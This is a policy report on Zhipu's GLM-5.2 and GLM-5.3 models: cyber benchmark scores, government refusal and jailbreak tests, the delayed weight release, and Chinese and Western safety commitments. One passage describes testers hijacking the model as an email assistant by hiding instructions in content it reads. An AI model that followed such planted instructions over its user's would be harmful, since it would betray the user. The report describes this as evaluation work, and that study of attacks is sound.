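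| Benchmark (score, %) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | no result | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
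| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025: school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 matches the American models on science questions and school mathematics, where every model now scores above 90%, but falls well behind on building cyberattacks and rewriting software. The coding benchmark PortBench is particularly informative because CAISI has kept its tasks private, so no developer could have trained on them. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

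CAISI is part of the government that put Zhipu on its Entity List, so a second opinion is useful. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 separately and reached a similar conclusion in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The model did about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each.

GLM-5.2 did less well on a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability, and noted that the best open-weight models of 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

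### What GLM-5.2 refused to do

CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse harmful requests, with mixed results. The testers wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyber attacks, and the model refused most of them. It also resisted the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed.

They then gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model has up to 300 turns to build a working attack from a software flaw. None of these tasks includes a stated criminal purpose, and GLM-5.2 never refused. A refusal rule of this kind stops attackers who admit what the attack is for, but it does much less against those who present the same work as ordinary security research, which many honest users would also be doing.

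GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models in CAISI's test, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct, so these results don't show that GLM-5.2 could help anyone make a pathogen.

The testers also tried to hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as an assistant with access to emails, calendars and documents. In a hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the assistant reads, such as an email, and the assistant follows them instead of its user's instructions. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

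CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters their developers run on their own servers, but tested GLM-5.2 without any, as a downloaded copy would run, so the comparison is not entirely like for like. Zhipu's paid service may block more requests. But a serious attacker would choose the unfiltered version and could also remove its refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

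These tests are better evidence of safety work inside Zhipu than anything in the surveys. The downloaded model refused requests and resisted hijacking without filters, so Zhipu had probably trained it to do so. Yet CAISI found that Zhipu had reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber capability, resistance to hijacking or refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* adds that Zhipu published no safety framework for the model and didn't answer questions from the technology site TechCrunch.

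### The release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026. This time it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quoted Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI as saying that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

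The reason was a jump in hacking ability. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training. Zhipu reports in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

| Benchmark, as reported by Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming software flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
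| ExploitBench: building attacks on known browser flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Zhipu ran these tests itself, but its 24.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench is close to the 21.4% CAISI measured. That makes the GLM-5.3 figures easier to believe, as does the high rating CAISI gave the model in September.

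Zhipu had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the model's ability to exploit flaws then grew beyond what the developers had intended. A developer that trains a model to find weaknesses in software could reasonably expect it to get better at exploiting them too. The Seoul commitments ask companies to set thresholds for this kind of risk in advance.

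Zhipu would also struggle to argue that the commitments don't cover a model that, by Zhipu's own figures, is slightly better than the best American models at finding flaws.

Zhipu gave selected security partners access first and reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. It also said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. That training addresses the weakness CAISI had reported a month earlier, though it isn't known whether Zhipu was responding to the report.

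Universities and security companies, including Tsinghua University, Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, took part in trials. They found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects and reported them to China's national vulnerability databases, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). This work was useful, since fixing those flaws before the weights came out would have made the release safer. But the trials mostly measured how well the model finds flaws, so they provide little evidence of how well the safeguards would withstand an attacker.

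The delay also covered only the full-sized model. While its weights were on hold, Zhipu released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, which had already been available on public platforms under the name Ox Alpha. Flash may have been much less dangerous, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives no cyber scores for it.

By September the full model's weights were public. The model card listed 410,074 downloads in a month, and other developers had uploaded three retrained versions and 37 compressed ones. Axios reported that Zhipu had acknowledged at the launch that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were out. Its verified-user programme therefore protected the most sensitive functions for only weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept such restrictions on their most capable hacking models with no set end date.

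The danger may be smaller than the scores imply, but the evidence for this comes from tests of Kimi K3, a rival Chinese open-weight model. American and British testers found in July that Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in about 20. By Zhipu's figures, GLM-5.3 scores far higher than Kimi K3 on that benchmark, so the finding is weak evidence about GLM-5.3.

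### Safety work without published thresholds

Zhipu does some work on severe risks despite the missing framework. It trained GLM-5.2 to refuse openly malicious requests, and it noticed that GLM-5.3 was unusually dangerous before releasing the weights. A company with no safety process would probably have missed the danger or not disclosed it.

Outsiders can't tell whether the two weeks of testing could have led Zhipu not to release the model. Zhipu gave an approximate release date when it announced the tests, which suggests that it expected the model to pass. It may have had good grounds for that, or it may have planned to release the weights regardless of the results. If Zhipu had published a framework, people could have compared the results with a threshold it had set before it knew the scores.

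The same problem makes it hard to follow Zhipu's reasoning from one model to the next. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, and Zhipu released its weights with no announced delay. A score of 54.4% led to a two-week delay. Perhaps Zhipu would withhold the weights altogether at 80%, but it has not published a threshold, and the employees who have to make that decision may not have one either. If they don't, they would be setting the limit after the model was finished, while customers and shareholders were waiting for it.

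Publishing the results of the August tests would have helped, even without a framework. Zhipu uses the model card to explain the time limits on its benchmarks and how it stopped the model from cheating, but gives no results for refusals, jailbreaks or retrained copies. The most useful result would show whether the safeguards still work after a few days of retraining.

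## How publication differs by country

By December 2025, nine of the eleven American signatories had published a safety framework, and none of the three Chinese signatories had. Three of the other six signatories, which came from four countries, had also published one. The table is based on METR's list from that month.

| Home country | Published | Not published | Doubtful, counted here as not published | Total |
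|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | Inflection AI | IBM | 9 of 11 |
| China | none | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu | none | 0 of 3 |
| South Korea | Naver | none | Samsung Electronics | 1 of 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute | none | 1 of 2 |
| Canada | Cohere | none | none | 1 of 1 |
| France | none | Mistral AI | none | 0 of 1 |
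| All signatories | 12 | 6 | 2 | 12 of 20 |

Later checks have not changed any of these entries. Stelling and colleagues list the same six companies as having promised to publish but failed to do so, in a version of their study revised in or after February 2026. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute checked seven signatories and found that Zhipu and Mistral still had not published a framework, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had. The last full count dates from early 2026, so one of the other four companies, such as MiniMax, could have published since.

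Companies that have frameworks keep revising them. METR now lists nine versions of Anthropic's, the latest numbered 3.4.

IBM and Samsung are hard to classify. In March 2025, METR (2025) said both had written "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments. By December it described IBM's as a summary of existing governance practices, and Samsung's as a framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on the phone or appliance itself. Stelling and colleagues did not score either document or count the two companies among those that broke their promise.

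Counting both companies as non-publishers seems right. The Seoul commitments include setting a threshold, and a company can describe its governance at length without doing so. A model small enough to run on a phone is also unlikely to be a frontier model. But both companies did respond, and METR mentions no comparable document from Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI.

### Chance, and what else the Chinese companies have in common

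If the eight non-publishers were a random draw from the twenty signatories, regardless of nationality, the chance that all three Chinese companies would be among them would be about 5%. There are 1,140 ways to pick three companies from twenty, and 56 of those include only non-publishers. If IBM and Samsung count as publishers, six non-publishers remain, and the chance falls to 20/1,140, or about 2%.

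Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, though not an absurd one, since anyone who looks at the list before choosing what to test will find some odd pattern in it. The bigger problem is that the calculation treats the Chinese companies as otherwise typical signatories.

These three companies aren't typical. All were start-ups when they signed, and none led the field. They also didn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on writing these frameworks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Forum's six members at the end of 2024 were all American. All six have published a framework.

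The same calculation gives quite different answers when the comparison group is closer to the Chinese companies.

| Comparison group | Non-publishers | Chance that they include all three Chinese companies | Chance if IBM and Samsung count as publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 signatories | 8 | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| The 14 outside the Frontier Model Forum | 8 | 15.4% | 5.5% |
| The 9 based outside the United States | 6 | 23.8% | 11.9% |
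| 7 smaller start-ups: Cohere, Inflection, Magic, Mistral and the three Chinese companies | 5 | 28.6% | 28.6% |

The Chinese companies' publication record is unremarkable compared with that of roughly similar start-ups. But the comparison covers only three Chinese companies and four others, so even a strong effect of nationality could easily go undetected.

Size and distance from the frontier don't fully explain which companies published. Magic and Cohere were small but still published, while the much larger IBM and Samsung produced only the doubtful documents. Naver and Cohere also published without leading the field. Both explanations now apply less to Zhipu, which has since become a highly valued listed company with a model good enough at hacking to surprise its own developers. Whatever kept Zhipu from publishing in 2025, it now has the money to produce a framework and needs one.

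### What the published frameworks contain

The frameworks differ in content, so a simple count overstates what some companies have published. METR also recorded what each of the twelve contained in December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six did all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and G42.

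Cohere's framework does none of them. It concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. These are real harms, but the Seoul commitments were mainly about severe risks and when to stop developing or deploying a model.

On this stricter count, fourteen signatories fell short, and the chance that a random fourteen would include all three Chinese companies is 364/1,140, or 32%. The Chinese companies thus differ from the others mainly in whether they published anything at all, and much less in whether they published what the Seoul text describes. Four of the six companies that met the stricter standard have weakened their pledges to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

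The most detailed comparison of quality comes from SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states how much risk it would accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework scores 0% if it doesn't mention a criterion, 50% if it covers it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if it could hardly do better. Firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones.

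The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them against set limits, treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process. Two researchers assigned the initial scores and two others reviewed them.

| Company | Home country | Overall | Identifying | Analysing | Treating | Governing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
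| OpenAI | United States | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | United States | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google | United States | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | United States | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | United States | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | United States | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | United States | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
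| Magic | United States | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | South Korea | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | Canada | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

The nine American frameworks average 21% and the other three average 14%. This difference is small compared with the range among the American companies, from 11% to 34%. G42's third place also needs some caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework, as the researchers disclose.

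If a company with no framework scored zero, Zhipu would be 8 points behind Cohere, while Cohere is 26 points behind Anthropic. By this measure, a weak framework is closer to no framework than to the best one available.

The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard. They call it aspirational, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. But a company could reach 54%, three times the median of 18%, just by copying the highest-scoring existing provision on each criterion. No company, however, scored above 10% for having a way to discover kinds of risk it hadn't already listed.

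A more serious limit of SaferAI's method is that it gives companies credit for making a commitment without testing whether the commitment is any good. A company could set its thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model and still score well for having them. The study also used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so Anthropic's score does not reflect the 2026 changes.

A framework also does not guarantee much about conduct. xAI, which the table at the start of this section counts as a publisher, included specific capability thresholds in its draft framework. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded those thresholds. It published no model card with the release, although it had promised to share test results. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained the thresholds.

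### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute grades companies' conduct as well as their documents, so it can compare companies that have no safety framework. Its outside experts read evidence in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The institute averages their grades in each area and then averages the areas. An A+ is worth 4.3 points, a C 2.0, and an F 0.

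The grades below come from the editions of July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026.

| Company | Home country | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | United States | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
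| Zhipu | China | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | United States | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | France | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

(The July 2026 edition gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Axios reported a C, which fits the score.)

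The three leading companies are all American, but nationality predicts little about how the others score. The three failing grades in July 2026 went to an American, a Chinese and a French company. Zhipu signed at Seoul and published nothing, but it outscored xAI, which has a framework, and Mistral, which also signed and published nothing.

Zhipu received a D- for safety frameworks despite not having one. The Future of Life Institute explains that reviewers gave some credit for signing safety commitments and for having a dedicated safety team. xAI, which has a framework, received a D, only a third of a grade higher.

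Zhipu's rise and fall are harder to interpret. Its score rose by 0.50 between July and December 2025, and DeepSeek's by 0.65, while no American company's score moved by more than 0.32. Zhipu had disclosed more about its risk assessments, and its grade in that area went from F to D+. But DeepSeek hadn't answered the institute's survey, which suggests that reviewers had also changed how they judged Chinese companies.

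The reports offer some support for this. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute cautioned that its index rewards self-governance and information sharing, norms that are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. In December, reviewers commended several practices that Chinese regulation requires. The panel had by then gained two members, including the Beijing researcher Yi Zeng. By July 2026, Zhipu had fallen back to an F for risk assessment, and the institute attributed its rating largely to China's regulatory environment.

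Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. No leader of the other eight companies signed it. His support for a ban is odd given that Zhipu has yet to publish thresholds for its current models, but it makes indifference to severe risks a less likely reason for the company's missing framework.

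Six to eight people decide the grades in each edition, and they can weigh the evidence within each area as they see fit. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and can't verify what companies tell it. Some of its measures also fit Chinese companies badly. One is whether a company has reported on its practices through a G7 process, and the institute notes that the Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country. The latest evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so Zhipu's D- doesn't reflect its decision in August to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

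### How well American companies keep voluntary promises

The Chinese companies' silence would look worse if companies elsewhere usually kept such promises. One way to check is to look at an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments, which sixteen companies, fourteen of them American, made to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting the weights, and reporting what the models can and can't do.

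Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored every company, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

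The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which customers want to know about anyway. On protecting model weights the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 67%.)

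Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, but their 92% average somewhat overstates their performance. Half of them made no models that generate audio or images and received the points anyway. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

Ten of the sixteen companies that made the White House pledges also signed at Seoul. The eight that published a framework had averaged 67.5% on those pledges, while the two that didn't, IBM and Inflection, had averaged 45%. Two companies are too few to prove anything, but the difference is consistent with only some companies having built up the staff and habits for disclosing safety work before Seoul. The Chinese companies had made no White House pledges and had less practice at this kind of disclosure.

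The study measures what companies disclosed, and most of the White House commitments didn't require disclosure. A company may therefore have protected its weights well and still scored zero. Zhipu, too, may have done more than it disclosed.

The American record on Seoul frameworks, 9 of 11, is surprisingly good compared with that 53%. The Seoul promise was probably easier to keep, because it called for one document by a fixed date, and a missing document is more embarrassing than an undisclosed security programme. For the same reasons, breaking it reflects worse on a company. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI failed on the part of the commitments that was easiest to fulfil and to check.

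### Laws that require a framework

California law now requires some of the American companies to publish a safety framework. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the state had passed the first law requiring frontier AI companies to disclose safety information about catastrophic risks. The law, SB 53, requires a "large frontier developer" to write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover thresholds for catastrophic risk and the safeguards the company will apply. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally, which the Seoul text doesn't specifically address.

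New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain similar duties, according to the Future of Life Institute. The laws differ more in their deadlines for reporting accidents. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, but only 24 hours in either state if the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone.

These laws can't explain why most American signatories first published frameworks. All twelve frameworks on METR's list existed by December 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, though companies may have anticipated it. The law more clearly affected what they did next. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and the Future of Life Institute found that five American companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. A large American developer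 that withdrew its framework today would break the law as well as a promise.

SB 53 could apply to a Chinese developer because its definition depends on size, not nationality. As enacted, it covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. None of the three Chinese signatories appears to qualify. Their latest reported revenues are all below $500 million, and Epoch AI estimates that training Zhipu's GLM-4.5 took less than a twentieth of the law's compute threshold.

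Zhipu is growing fast enough to pass the first test fairly soon, though a shortage of computing power might keep it from passing the second. If it passed both, California would have to enforce its law against a Beijing company whose models anyone can download for free.

The European Union's rules are more likely to apply to Zhipu. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to mitigate the risks they pose, and the European Commission has issued a voluntary Code of Practice to help them comply. Companies may comply with the Act in other ways, but they must comply, so the Code's framework is close to mandatory. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

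A company that signs the Code's safety chapter has to manage four risks by default: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also has to give the EU's AI Office its framework and a report on each model, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. These documents go to a regulator, so a company can comply without publishing them in full.

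This may explain why Mistral signed the Code but has no public framework, while Meta refused to sign and has one. Mistral may well have written a framework that only officials have read. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also signed, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists Amazon, IBM and Microsoft as signatories. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute urged Zhipu to consider signing, but six months later the company had taken no public position.

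The European rules apply to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, as AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes. The stricter safety duties depend on a model's size and power. The EU's threshold for these duties is ten times lower than California's. GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 fell below the EU threshold, but newer Chinese models such as GLM-5.4 and MiniMax's M4 may well exceed it.

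If they do, Zhipu and MiniMax will have to give the EU evidence that they manage severe risks, whether or not they sign the Code. Writing a framework would be the obvious way to provide it. But they could send the framework to the AI Office without publishing it, which would satisfy the EU regulator but still break their Seoul commitments.

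## What Chinese companies promised at home

MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu signed a separate set of safety promises in China in December 2024, two months before MiniMax and 01.AI appeared on the Seoul list. These promises, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), or AIIA commitments, have seventeen original signatories. The other fourteen include most of the big developers missing from the Seoul list: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud business Volcano Engine. The rest are Ant Group, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

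The AIIA commitments therefore cover far more of the Chinese industry than the Seoul commitments do. But they omit the most demanding Seoul commitment, which is to withhold a dangerous model.

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China is a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its secretariat is CAICT, the ministry's research institute, which tested one of Zhipu's models in 2025. Singer (2025) argues in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the ministry's backing gives the promises particular weight. The alliance produced recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, which Chinese regulators later used as the basis for their rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that signed the 2024 promises therefore had some reason to expect them to become law too.

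The same backing makes each signature weaker evidence that a company plans to change anything. A company that needs regulators' goodwill may sign whatever a ministry's institute proposes.

### The July 2025 update

CAICT, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others released a revised text at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. They released it as the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutes that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Five companies that had not signed in December signed the new version, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) note in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was absent from this second round.

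The first five commitments hardly changed. The full text, which the security news site Secrss (2025) republished, adds a seventh commitment on international cooperation and public education. The sixth now includes a promise to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios. That could cover biological or cyber weapons, although the text names neither.

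The 2025 revision also dropped the companies' 2024 promise to assess "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, without replacing it. So although the revision improved the commitments on misuse, it weakened them on loss of human control.

### Compared with Seoul

Singer concludes from the shared wording that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text. The two texts are most alike on testing and transparency, and least alike on thresholds and what a company does when a model reaches one.

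| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments | How the Chinese text compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models in general | Stronger |
| Testing | Assess severe risks before deployment | Red-team models before each release or update, with priority for general ability and reliability | Stronger on timing, weaker on dangerous capabilities |
| Thresholds | Set the point at which a severe risk is intolerable | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" | Weaker |
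| Refusal to deploy | Withhold a model if its risks stay above the threshold | No such promise | Absent |
| Open-weight releases | No specific rule | "Appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" | Stronger, but vague |
| Transparency | Report publicly, except where this adds risk or reveals sensitive commercial information | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limitations and potential risks | Similar promise in other words, without the exceptions |
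| Publishing a framework | By the Paris summit in February 2025 | No document or date | Weaker |
| Security | Mainly protecting unreleased weights | Guard against data poisoning, encrypt data, run penetration tests and plan for incidents | Stronger, except on theft of weights |
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources | Name a leader and set up a specialised team | More specific |
| Outside testers | Explain whether they take part | General oversight by "all stakeholders" | Weaker |

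The broad coverage closes a loophole, since a developer can't escape the AIIA commitments by arguing that its model trails the leaders.

The testing promise is also more definite in that it applies to every update. But companies are to prioritize testing a model's understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and its performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. These tests mostly measure how well a model works. A developer could show that its model gives sound medical advice without testing whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

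"Baselines" are the closest thing to Seoul's thresholds. A company could write a baseline that worked like a threshold, for instance by ruling out any model that lets amateurs attack a power grid. But the text doesn't call for this, and it sets no consequence for a model that fails to meet the baseline.

Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when the government, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, wanted to show that it was embracing AI. That may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list, with its promise to stop, only two months later.

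The open-source clause matters more in China than it would elsewhere because so many Chinese developers release their weights. Zhipu's delay in releasing the GLM-5.3 weights is plausibly an example of the "appropriate safety measures" required by the clause. Zhipu has not published a framework, which breaks the promise it made in Seoul but not the one it made in China.

### Evidence that companies kept the promises

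When CAICT announced the July 2025 update, it said it would help the signatories implement the commitments through "disclosure actions" and testing. How much disclosure followed is disputed. A reader commenting on the article by Elmgren and colleagues claims that DeepSeek and other large companies had already disclosed on a CAICT web page that month how they were carrying out the original commitments. The reader also calls the second round a plan for future work that companies had not yet been asked to sign.

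If the comment is right, DeepSeek's absence means little, and the alliance has at least collected accounts from the companies themselves. But the second part of the comment is hard to reconcile with the fact that five companies signed the update. The comment is also unsupported, which makes it weak evidence, and a company's own account would not show whether it had tested a model for severe risks.

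Published test results would be better evidence, but they are rare. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that only three of the thirteen Chinese developers surveyed by the consultancy Concordia AI had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence but has not disclosed the results.

In a November 2025 report on its own tests, CAICT rated two of fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team as high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get a model to produce complete attack code. That comes close to a dangerous-capability evaluation in the sense of the Seoul commitments.

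In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register models for a new round of safety assessments in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). This goes further than the Seoul commitments, which set up no testing body. But companies that expect to do badly need not register, and a certificate for a model does not show whether its developer has kept its other promises.

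The July 2025 text appears to be the latest version of the main commitments. The alliance has since given much of its attention to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for users. Thirteen companies have signed separate commitments on agent safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). When the open-source agent OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, the alliance advised organisations to monitor it in real time and shut it down if it behaved abnormally.

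### What the state requires before release

Chinese developers also work under rules they did not choose. In *AI Policy in China*, Ng describes these rules as layers, ranging from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The risks that most concerned the drafters of the Seoul commitments appear mainly in the less binding layers.

| Document | Date | Legal force | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
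| Interim Measures for generative AI services | August 2023 | Binding | Content, discrimination, individual rights, reliability |
| Basic Security Requirements (GB/T 45654-2025) | April 2025 | Recommended standard | 31 risks, mostly in the same areas |
| Emergency Response Guidelines | September 2025 | Guidance | Security incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment | October 2025 | Law, but with no new duties for AI developers | State support for AI security and oversight |
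| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance | A wide range, including loss of control and catastrophic risk |

The Interim Measures are the main rules in the system. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, applies them to public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Providers of these services must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They must show that each model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's rights, and is reasonably transparent and reliable.

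After release, a provider that discovers illegal content or misuse must promptly stop the output, correct the problem and inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Separate rules on deepfakes require providers to remove harmful material, keep records and report it.

The 2025 standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these general duties into specific checks. A developer prepares documents showing that its training data complied with the rules, that its staff labelled the data properly, and that it has a plan for monitoring the service. It then has the model assessed against 31 security risks. The standard is formally only recommended, but it sets out what the compulsory assessment involves, so ignoring it would make registration harder.

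None of this obliges a developer to find out whether its model could help make a biological weapon or escape human control. In a February 2024 draft of the requirements, regulators told developers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites the draft as a precedent for adding tests for such risks to the current standard.

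The emergency guidelines come closer to addressing severe risk. They sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and they advise developers on preparation, early warning, response and recovery. They also recommend automated monitoring of prompts and responses.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

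Binding law has moved more slowly. The October 2025 change to the Cybersecurity Law is mainly a policy signal and puts no new obligations on AI developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a regulator that has become cautious about new binding rules and exerts influence through a standards committee, TC260.

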